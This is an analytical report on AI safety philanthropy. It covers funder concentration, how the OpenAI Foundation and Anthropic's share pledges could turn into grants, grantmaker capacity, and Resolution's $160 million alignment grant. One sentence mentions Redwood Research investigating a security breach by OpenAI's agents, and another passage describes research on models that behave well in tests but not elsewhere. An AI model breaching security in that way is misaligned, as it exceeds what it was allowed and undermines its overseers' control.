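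Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". He wrote that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches.

But the letter also shows how a dominant funder can steer research without giving orders. In early 2025 the funder's technical safety team published a detailed list of research directions and invited proposals. Partly because of this invitation, the team's grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 of them. Anyone looking for money that year had a strong reason to choose a topic on the list. Some recipients would have worked on the same topics anyway, so the increase doesn't measure how many changed direction.

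Researchers whose ideas fall outside funders' listed priorities have few places to apply. According to Manifund, only six of the 13 funders it lists take general applications, and those six expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8 per cent of the total for all 13. Coefficient Giving invites applications for particular programmes, but it usually finds grantees through its own research, as do Macroscopic and Astralis. A researcher their staff don't know may have no way to propose a good idea to them.

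The smaller donors have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and in how advanced AIs might cooperate, while Astralis funds work in Asia and Europe. These differences are good evidence that donors affect which subjects get money. They also mean that a new donor can make a new kind of institution possible even if the donor is small compared with Coefficient Giving.

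### What protects an institution

FAR.AI illustrates both the value and the limits of having several funders. It named five main supporters for the $30 million it secured in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an industry-backed AI safety fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents this diversity as a way to stay independent and survive changes in funding conditions.

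But Coefficient Giving's three-year grant makes up about 95 per cent of the $30 million. FAR.AI's concentration index is therefore about 0.9, far higher than the field's. The industry-backed fund is winding down, and about half of SFF's money now comes from Moskovitz. FAR.AI's smaller funders could not replace Coefficient Giving if it left, but they already know FAR.AI's work and could decide on a larger grant sooner than a new funder could.

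The length of the main grant probably protects FAR.AI more than the number of its funders does. Three years is long enough to offer people proper jobs and to look for other donors before the money ends. General support would protect it further, since it could then change its plans without asking permission. Neither a long grant nor general support helps much if the donor goes bankrupt. ProPublica had received only the first instalment of a three-year grant when this happened to its donor. Getting all the money at the start would usually be safer, but creditors may then be able to demand more of it back.

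Reserves protect against both kinds of risk, but a group with one dominant donor needs large ones. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and would need 18 months to replace its largest donor. To avoid cuts, the nonprofit would need $14.25 million in reserve if that donor provides 95 per cent of its income, but only $6 million if the donor provides 40 per cent. Few donors will give a charity more than a year's budget to hold in reserve, so finding more funders is often the only realistic way to make reserves sufficient.

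SFF addresses this problem differently, by sharing evaluation among many people. In 2026, 12 part-time recommenders, working in three groups, advised its donors. About 40 other people can each approve faster grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant whom one evaluator dislikes may therefore interest another. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor for the 2026 main round. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the $63.1 million recommended in that round, and Moskovitz is funding the other $29 million.

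Having many evaluators doesn't by itself make funding more secure. The FTX Future Fund had more than 100 people choosing grants, but all of those grants depended on the same exchange. SFF's donors also keep the final say, and applicants can't easily predict their decisions. SFF had estimated that the Freedom Track, one of the three groups, would distribute $2–4 million, but it ended up with $31.2 million.

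The 2026 round also caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, according to Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises SFF's rounds. He said the company did not go ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. The company has since set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding advice on disputed grants. One of them, FAR.AI, receives money from SFF and now also advises on who else should get it.

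Astralis pools money as well as decisions. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and says that none dominates. If one went bankrupt or lost interest, Astralis's grantees would probably get smaller grants but would not lose all their funding from it. Astralis expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving plans to give, so most of the field can't yet rely on this protection.

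## How shares in AI companies become grants

Shares in AI companies are the largest potential source of new money for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic, its employees and its founders have promised large holdings to charity. At the latest published values, these shares are worth about $430 billion, more than 200 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. However, only a small part of this value can become safety grants in any one year.

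### The chain from shares to grants

A shareholder's yearly giving to AI safety depends on five things:

yearly safety grants = number of shares × price × fraction that can be sold × yearly payout rate × fraction given to safety

Suppose a donor holds 100 million shares priced at $80, worth $8 billion, and can sell half of them this year for $4 billion. If the donor pays out 5 per cent of that $4 billion, charities get $200 million, and if a tenth of that goes to AI safety, safety groups get $20 million. A newspaper could truthfully report a pledge of $8 billion, but safety groups would receive 0.25 per cent of it that year.

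After a stock market listing, lockups usually prevent insiders from selling their shares for several months. When the lockups end, many insiders can sell at about the same time, which can push the price down just as donors want to raise cash. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market, so its foundation would have to find private buyers.

The payout rate depends partly on the legal form of the organisation that holds the money. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Public charities, ordinary companies and donor-advised funds have no such minimum. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts in shares, gets any tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. Donors can't take the shares back, but they can leave them in the account for years.

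### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation received its stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. At the end of that year, it held $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

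The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its assets. A 5 per cent payout would have been $8.35 billion, about 200 times as much. The foundation doesn't have to pay out that much because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains.

The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation, which had owned the shares for only two months. It started 2025 with about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so it gave away nearly three times what it started with. In 2024 OpenAI made only $7.5 million in grants.

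Hardly any of the 2025 money went to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told the Chronicle that this was "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. In March its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If approvals count, it reached its target months early, though grantees were still waiting for much of the money.

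| OpenAI Foundation | Sum | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Commitments approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| One year's payout at 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Long-term commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |

The $25 billion commitment has no deadline. OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle a timetable, and the foundation has since said only that it will invest the money "in the years ahead". Spending it would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or three years at a 5 per cent payout.

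AI resilience is the foundation's name for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. In June 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. The last area covers independent testing, public systems for checking models in use, and alignment research.

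If the foundation split the $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million. Broader definitions of AI safety also include work on pandemics and cyberattacks. But even if the full $130 million that Zaremba announced in June counted, it would be just over half of the $250 million that Manifund guessed the foundation would give to AI safety in 2026. The foundation has approved more grants since June, so the guess could still be right.

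The foundation's other programmes compete for the same money. Its first life sciences grants, in April, came to $100 million. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million, given in October to 163 local nonprofits to explore uses of AI. The recipients include a legal aid office in California, a newsroom in Hawaii, and a jazz school in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. These may be good grants, but they don't fund testing of frontier models.

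### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 set a public price for the shares behind three separate promises. The company has set aside shares in a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged some of their shares, and the company matches those pledges. The seven founders have said they will give away most of what they own.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares in Anthropic, 5 per cent of the company as of June 2026. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, their third day of trading, making the fund's holding worth about $74 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline, reportedly the listing price of $83 a share.

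The first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share, when the original shares would be worth $105 billion and the additional ones about $42 billion. A 42 per cent rise in the share price would therefore double the value of the fund, provided the board chose to add the shares.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. It can give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Much of Anthropic's own public-benefit work, including its safety research, will stay inside the company, and the fund is meant for other kinds of giving. Anthropic has not excluded grants to outside safety groups, but it has suggested using the fund to address AI's effects on jobs.

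**Employees' pledges** are a more promising source of safety grants. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with $53 billion at $95 a share. For a match that large, about $15 billion of the pledges must have come from employees with the higher match rate. A fairly small group of early staff may therefore decide where most of this money goes. Olson writes that some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it does the most good and has long funded AI safety. The movement also funds global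 health and animal welfare.

**The founders' pledges** are potentially the largest of the three. The founders together own about 1.69 billion shares, and each has pledged 80 per cent of their holdings. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price, about $59. At the listing price three weeks later, the same shares were worth $112 billion.

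Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. No court could make a founder honour one, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. The table values shares in all three channels at $87.64 each.

| Channel | Value | When the money can move | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced | Anthropic has contributed the shares but decides when to spend them |
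| Employees' pledges and company match | About $70 billion | For most holders, by mid-May 2027, or sooner after results for the first quarter of 2027 | Shares may then wait in donor-advised funds |
| Founders' pledges | About $118 billion | Partly around mid-May 2027. The rest by 18 November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | Voluntary and revocable |

The founders could also use private foundations, which are subject to the 5 per cent payout rule, or donor-advised funds, which are not. Sataua reports that a founder retains a say over the founders' special voting share by keeping just 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing.

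There is some reason to expect the founders to give. In KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, then doctoral students, discussed which charities could do the most good on a car trip. Amodei was writing publicly about his own donations by 2010. But even sincere pledges can go unpaid, as most of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015 did.

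### How much could reach safety groups

The three Anthropic channels add up to about $263 billion. TechCrunch's widely quoted total of $156 billion leaves out the founders and uses a share price of about $95. Both totals are the value of shares on a particular day, not estimates of yearly grants.

The table below applies the chain of steps to the $263 billion twice. Nobody yet knows the real percentages, so it uses assumed ones to show how the steps combine.

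| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Value after a change in share price | $131 billion (price halves) | $263 billion (no change) |
| Shares that donors hand over and can sell | 25%: $33 billion | 75%: $197 billion |
| Paid out in one year | 5%: $1.6 billion | 15%: $30 billion |
| Given to AI safety | 5%: $82 million | 25%: $7.4 billion |

The high result is 90 times the low one. In the low case, safety groups would get slightly less than the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. In the high case, they would get about four times what the field's main funders expected to give in 2026, but less than 3 per cent of the headline figure.

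In this example, the share price matters least, although most news coverage concentrates on it. Halving the price halves the grants, while giving 25 per cent to safety instead of 5 per cent increases them fivefold. A nonprofit planning for 2028 would learn more from a few hundred employees' charitable preferences than from the stock market.

Anthropic's own giving so far suggests that a low fraction of grants will go to work on AI safeguards. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. The first recipients of the San Francisco money included a food bank, a shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This was the only money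 for safeguards, about 9 per cent of the $440 million total, and it was not charitable giving. Employees and founders may choose quite differently, and these sums exclude the safety research that Anthropic funds directly.

The steps also affect each other. If the share price fell sharply, some donors would probably wait for it to recover before selling, and a founder who had pledged 80 per cent of a much larger fortune might reconsider. A 50 per cent fall in price could then cut grants by much more than half.

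Delay can hurt safety groups even when the money eventually arrives. Suppose an employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund in May 2027 and takes a year to choose recipients. A safety group would first receive the money in mid-2028, 18 months after the headlines about Anthropic's listing. A group with enough cash for only eight months can't hire staff on the expectation of that grant. However, the fund can sell the shares early and hold cash while the employee decides, which protects the future grants from a fall in Anthropic's share price.

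Some forecasts of AI safety funding look too high. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) forecast that the next wave would bring $40 billion a year, depending on the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. That is 9 per cent of the $430 billion held by or promised to charity at the two companies. If a quarter of donations went to safety, donors would have to pay out $160 billion a year for safety to receive $40 billion, and would use up the $430 billion in under three years. Early investors in both companies will give as well, but $40 billion a year is more believable as an upper figure for all causes than as a forecast for AI safety.

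### When the companies' value pays for their critics

Redwood Research investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, and Stan notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. If groups like Redwood come to rely on donors whose wealth is in AI shares, their budgets for examining AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' value.

Swings in the value of a fund's shares could be very large compared with the field's funding. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The Public Benefit Fund lost about $20 billion over that time, nearly 11 times what all the main safety funders expected to give in 2026. No grantee lost anything, because the fund had not promised anyone money. If it had promised fixed sums based on the opening price, it would have had to sell over a quarter more shares to pay them.

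OpenAI's value is harder to follow from day to day, but the foundation is just as exposed to changes in it. EconoTimes reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Investors had valued OpenAI on the assumption that it would grow fast. If they lower their estimate, the foundation's $167 billion will shrink too.

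Having many donors gives little protection if they all depend on the same company. Anthropic's founders, its employees and its Public Benefit Fund would count as separate funders in the funder concentration index, which would make the field look much more diverse. But they would all depend on Anthropic's share price, as the FTX Foundation's four donors all depended on one exchange. Anthropic is a listed company with audited accounts and very large sales, so a sudden collapse like FTX's is much less likely. A long fall in its share price is quite possible, though, and would affect all these donors at once.

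Some connection between AI share prices and safety budgets is useful. If AI companies become far more valuable because their models are far more powerful, safety groups will have more work to do and donors will have more to give. If AI disappoints, the field will need less money. Donors sometimes buy shares in an industry they worry about for this reason.

That argument holds only when share prices fall because AI has become less powerful. Cheap competitors could ruin a company's profits while spreading dangerous abilities more widely. A serious accident could halve a developer's share price just when outside investigators were most needed. Successful safety regulation might also lower profits, leaving donors to the groups that campaigned for it with less money.

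The main reply to these worries is that no other source offers comparable sums. By TechCrunch's count, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, and Anthropic's promises, excluding the founders' pledges, equal nearly a quarter of that. If Anthropic's share price fell by 90 per cent, the Public Benefit Fund would still hold $7.4 billion, about four times the safety field's expected funding for 2026. The field might wait decades for equally large donors with no connection to AI.

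Taylor has defended the link between the foundation's assets and OpenAI's shares as a way to make more money available for giving. This is a good argument for accepting some of the money but a weaker one for leaving it all in shares. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, plans to press the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI share prices collapse.

Foundations have handled similar wealth in two ways. When Californian health insurers stopped being nonprofits in the 1990s, regulators made them put their charitable assets into new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation has kept control of the drug companies that fund it, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it makes large, predictable grants each year. Critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, while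 the OpenAI Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company as of January 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation could make safety funding predictable by selling a small part of its assets. At the $250 million a year that Manifund guessed for 2026, ten years of grants would cost $2.5 billion, or 1.5 per cent of the foundation's assets. If it sold that much and held the money in cash or bonds, safety groups could plan for a decade whatever happened to OpenAI's value. The foundation would still benefit from nearly all of any future growth, and it would keep control of the company, which comes from its right to appoint the directors. Anthropic could do the same for outside safety groups by selling about 3.4 per cent of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund.

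## Why more money does not at once produce more institutions

Even if donors sell billions of dollars of AI shares in 2027, safety groups will be able to spend only part of the money well that year. A field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend well in a given time, depends on how many founders, researchers, projects and grantmakers it has. Even a rich donor needs time to increase any of these.

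### From a donor's decision to a working institution

A donor who wants a new institution first needs a founder. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving writes that its staff define a project that would fill a gap, look for someone to run it, and persuade that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than assessing unsolicited applications. The founder then has to develop the idea, build a team and test the approach. Coefficient Giving's first-stage grants for this work last 9 to 18 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

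A grantmaker also has to assess the plan, which is now often the quickest step. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days, according to its report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Resolution, the alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, waited six weeks.

| Grant | Time to a decision | Source |
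|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, small projects (up to $20,000) | 5 days on average | Manifund |
| BlueDot Impact, career changes (up to $200,000) | 12 days on average | Manifund |
| $10 million for an AI safety institute for mathematicians | 12 days after the first conversation | Coefficient Giving |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days (median) | Bergal and colleagues |
| $160 million for Resolution | Six weeks after the first conversation | Resolution |
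| Coefficient Giving, training programmes and events | Up to three months | Manifund |

Large grants don't take much longer than small ones. Resolution waited about two weeks longer than a typical applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose average grant was about $37,000.

Some research is hard to assess, even for a funder with plenty of time and money. When Oliver Habryka recommended that the Long-Term Future Fund give $100,000 to the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, he relied mainly on other people's opinions of her, because he had found nobody who could explain her work to him in a fairly simple way.

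Founders still have to hire staff after a grant arrives. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to grow to about 50 over the next year. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch.

There are no comparable figures for buying compute. Resolution does not plan any large training runs, so it can rent chips and pay for access to existing models. But it expects that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that have weak security, and good security takes time and specialist staff.

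Results take the longest to appear. Coefficient Giving's second-stage grants last 18 to 36 months. The two stages together take 27 to 54 months, though a founder who does well can apply for the second after three months. A donor who backs a founder in January 2027 may therefore not be able to judge the new institution until some time between autumn 2028 and summer 2031.

The number of new institutions is limited by whichever input is scarcest, whether that is money, founders or grantmakers' capacity to assess proposals. If grantmakers could assess 200 new organisations a year but found only 30 good founders, each able to use $3 million, they could spend $90 million well. Doubling the donor's budget would not raise that amount, but finding ten more good founders would raise it to $120 million.

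### A surplus in 2021, a shortage in 2023

People in the field have argued for years about whether it lacks money or people. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021) argued that the effective altruism movement had far more money than people to spend it. Donors had committed about $46 billion, while the movement had about 7,400 active members and was spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the committed money.

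80,000 Hours illustrated the surplus with "semi-made-up numbers". It assumed that donors could spend 2 per cent of their capital each year for ever, and that they would employ 30 per cent of the members at $100,000 each:

yearly surplus = 2% of committed money − (members × 30% × $100,000)

For 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 members, the surplus was $200 million − $75 million = $125 million. For 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 members, it was $1 billion − $225 million = $775 million.

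80,000 Hours concluded that the movement was short of three kinds of people: researchers who could think of large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could assess them. It usually valued one more suitable person in such a role above an extra $3 million a year in donations. It also explained that AI safety was especially slow to absorb money because, unlike biosecurity, the field had no existing community of researchers for donors to fund.

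More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX and disappeared when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Under the formula, the remaining $29.6 billion would still provide $592 million a year, more than twice the $225 million needed for salaries. Yet by 2023 many AI safety groups could not raise enough money.

One reason is that the formula leaves out how fast funders want to spend their money. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for protecting the long-term future, including those for AI safety, and later resumed them with a higher standard. Staff had ranked nearly all such grants from the previous 18 months, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the money would have met the new standard (Karnofsky 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*).

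Karnofsky gave three reasons: the loss of other donors, the fall in Meta's share price, and growth in the number of people and projects seeking money. Open Philanthropy's donors had more money but were saving it for later, and he wanted the capital to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5 per cent return, a donor can spend about 8 per cent of the original sum each year for 20 years, or 5.5 per cent for 50 years. He still expected Open Philanthropy's total giving in these areas to stay level or rise.

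Smaller funders were running out of money. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, enough for about a month of grants at its recent rate. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had paused the lowest-rated 40 per cent of the grants it considered good enough to make.

That month the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked promising people and projects, but that within a month or two they had come to lack money instead. He was relying on conversations, but the fund's accounts support him.

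Open Philanthropy had money but too few staff to assess grants. Skoglund and Jona (2023) reported in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* that in September 2023 it had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. The wider team was trying to fill 16 posts. A researcher might therefore fail to get $20,000 from a small fund that had run out of money, while Open Philanthropy, with billions, had nobody free to read the proposal.

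Having few grantmakers also favours large applicants. One commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work as a large one, a busy grantmaker will prefer the large one. The commenter suggested that a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an individual could get $10,000.

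Small projects were still short of money in 2026. In April, *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million test round and argued that the field lacked the grantmakers to handle the billions of dollars it expected. The round attracted 581 applications. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the organisers funded 33, averaging about $30,000 each. At that average, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million. Some of them may have been weak despite the endorsement, but this round was short of money rather than reviewers.

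### Coefficient Giving's expansion in 2026

Coefficient Giving no longer paces its spending as cautiously as Karnofsky did. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. The next month it wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time".

Coefficient Giving granted so much money by changing how it makes decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff do shorter investigations and encourage successful grantees to ask for more money, including for compute and higher salaries. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. However, it has not announced a lower standard of quality, and it expects to keep rejecting some good proposals.

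Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and because it expects new donors to arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. If Coefficient Giving is right, its spending in 2026 will enable the field to use more of other donors' money in 2028.

New founders are an important part of this plan. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which funds new AI safety organisations at three levels: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow, and $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional teams or proven organisations. It also pays a bounty for successful referrals and employs talent scouts.

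Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", although the organization's September statement attributed the problem to a shortage of staff time. Both can be true, because finding founders takes grantmakers' time. But an open call can create more work than it saves. Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission, and it automatically rejects any that its software identifies as AI-written.

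BlueDot Impact looks for people at an earlier stage. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes (*Rapid Grants*). An early post, *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, reported 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing. Its *Grants* now lists 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million and 84 larger grants worth $5.3 million for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. In September 2026, BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's grants for career changes.

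Small grants let people try the work before anyone has to trust them to run an institution, but they can't put much money to use. A Rapid Grant averages about $3,200, so Coefficient Giving would need to make more than 300,000 of them to spend $1 billion, while six grants the size of Resolution's would use nearly all of it.

### How much money each grantmaker handles

A funder's yearly giving per staff member is a rough measure of how stretched its staff are. The first row of the table comes from Berger's review of Open Philanthropy's 2023 work and covers all its causes. The other rows use Manifund's expected giving and staff estimates for AI safety in 2026.

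| Funder | Yearly giving | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all causes, 2023 | Over $750 million | About 110 | $6.8 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13.3 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million (a guess) | 3 publicly named | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11.1 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | $9.1 million |
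| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | $8.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | $6.4 million |

Coefficient Giving's AI staff each handle about twice as much money as Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2023. Its count of 75 AI staff includes a share of the people in operations and communications. If only the 43 who work on AI grant teams are counted, each handles $23 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is harder to compare, because its ten staff mostly organise the process and 12 part-time recommenders assess the applications.

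One person can renew a large grant to a familiar organisation faster than they can find ten new founders, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean careless work. It does show why Coefficient Giving wants more grantmakers, but in mid-October, just after a hiring round for its AI teams, its careers page listed no open roles. New grantmakers also need time before they can judge projects alone.

### Resolution's $160 million

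Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to an organisation only weeks old. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, launched it as Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution and opened their first hiring round, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously the UK institute's chief scientist.

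AI companies mostly look for bad behaviour in their models and then train it away. Before anyone builds a superintelligent system, Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One method it will study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can spot mistakes. Some of Resolution's researchers hope to prove that, under stated assumptions, enough training with debate makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Others will study how a model's behaviour develops during training, which could help them decide when to intervene.

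The founders want several teams in the same organisation to try these different approaches, so that a partial success in one can fill a gap in another. They don't claim that any one approach will probably work. They also plan to use AI systems for much of the mathematics and experiments.

The grant consists of $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving has promised enough for a large organisation without assuming that Resolution will grow into one. The two organisations have not published the exact conditions. If Resolution reached 80 staff, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads, the base funding would cover them for 2.7 years, with nothing left for compute.

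A donor could have afforded this grant in 2021. 80,000 Hours estimated then that Moskovitz and Tuna had committed $22.5 billion to charity, so $160 million would have been less than 1 per cent of it. But much of what the money now pays for was not yet available. The AI Security Institute, whose alignment team was one of the co-founders, did not exist. Resolution says automated experiments became practical with the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025. It also cites AI's recent progress in mathematics, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

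Waiting for a good opportunity can leave a field with fewer people to pursue it. The same $160 million in 2021 could still have paid theorists to work without AI, and might also have paid to train some of the experienced researchers that Resolution is now trying to hire.

### The risks of growing fast

Faster decisions could let weak projects through. Another commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* thought FTX's standard was so low that it had probably funded some projects nobody should have funded, as well as good ones whose founders lacked connections or wrote poor applications. A strict grantmaker avoids funding the weak projects but rejects more of the good ones.

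Grantmakers may also learn very little from their mistakes. Coefficient Giving warns founders that nonprofits have no signal comparable to a company's sales, and that success means avoiding a catastrophe, which is nearly impossible to measure. In 2022 Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for three programmers building the forecasting site Manifold Markets. More than a year later, Zhang thought the team had done well but was less sure what the grant had achieved. FTX's collapse had also made the grant more costly than it had seemed at the time.

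Higher pay is another risk. Habryka used to set researchers' stipends about 30 per cent below industry pay. In Bergal and colleagues' report, he wrote that many good projects could no longer afford their earlier stipends after FTX collapsed, and he wondered whether the fund should cut pay and accept losing some talented people. Coefficient Giving is now encouraging grantees to raise salaries. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that frontier labs offer.

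Suppose donors have $100 million a year for researchers. They can employ 500 people at $200,000 each, but only 333 at $300,000. If the higher salaries draw people out of AI companies, the field gains researchers it could not otherwise have had, but if they mostly move people between nonprofits, donors pay more for the same work.

Resolution's founders left a government institute and a smaller nonprofit to start it, so the number of institutions has grown faster than the number of researchers. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the people other new organisations need. It does not plan to train researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so the field will depend on others to replace the people it hires.

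Funders compete for staff as well. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor, Manifund reports, and had announced no awards from two calls for proposals whose decisions were due that summer. Belinsky's departure may not have caused the delay, but a programme with about two staff can't easily manage without its leader.

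Rapid growth can also leave a new institution dependent on a single funder. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so 40 to 80 jobs could soon depend on one donor's decision. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results, and it expects much of the field's new money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing. Its founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if they found alignment was too hard.

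## Company money and the independence of safety research

Resolution is independent of the AI companies but still needs their newest models. Many safety researchers are in the same position. They can depend on an AI company without taking its money, because it also controls unreleased models, chips, data on how people use its products, and many of the best-paid jobs in the field.

### What a company can withhold

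| Tie to the company | What the company can withhold | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Salary inside a laboratory | Compute, permission to publish, shares, the job itself | Leave, without the data or the models |
| Grant to an outsider | The next grant | Look for another funder |
| Free compute or model access | Early access, or details such as a model's reasoning | Study older or open-weight models |
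| Consulting or testing contract | The next contract, or consent to publish | Work for several clients |
| Hope of a future job | An offer | Very little, since nobody has to make a threat |

Free access to a company's models can give the company more leverage over a safety research group than a grant does. A group that loses a grant can apply to other funders, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased models.

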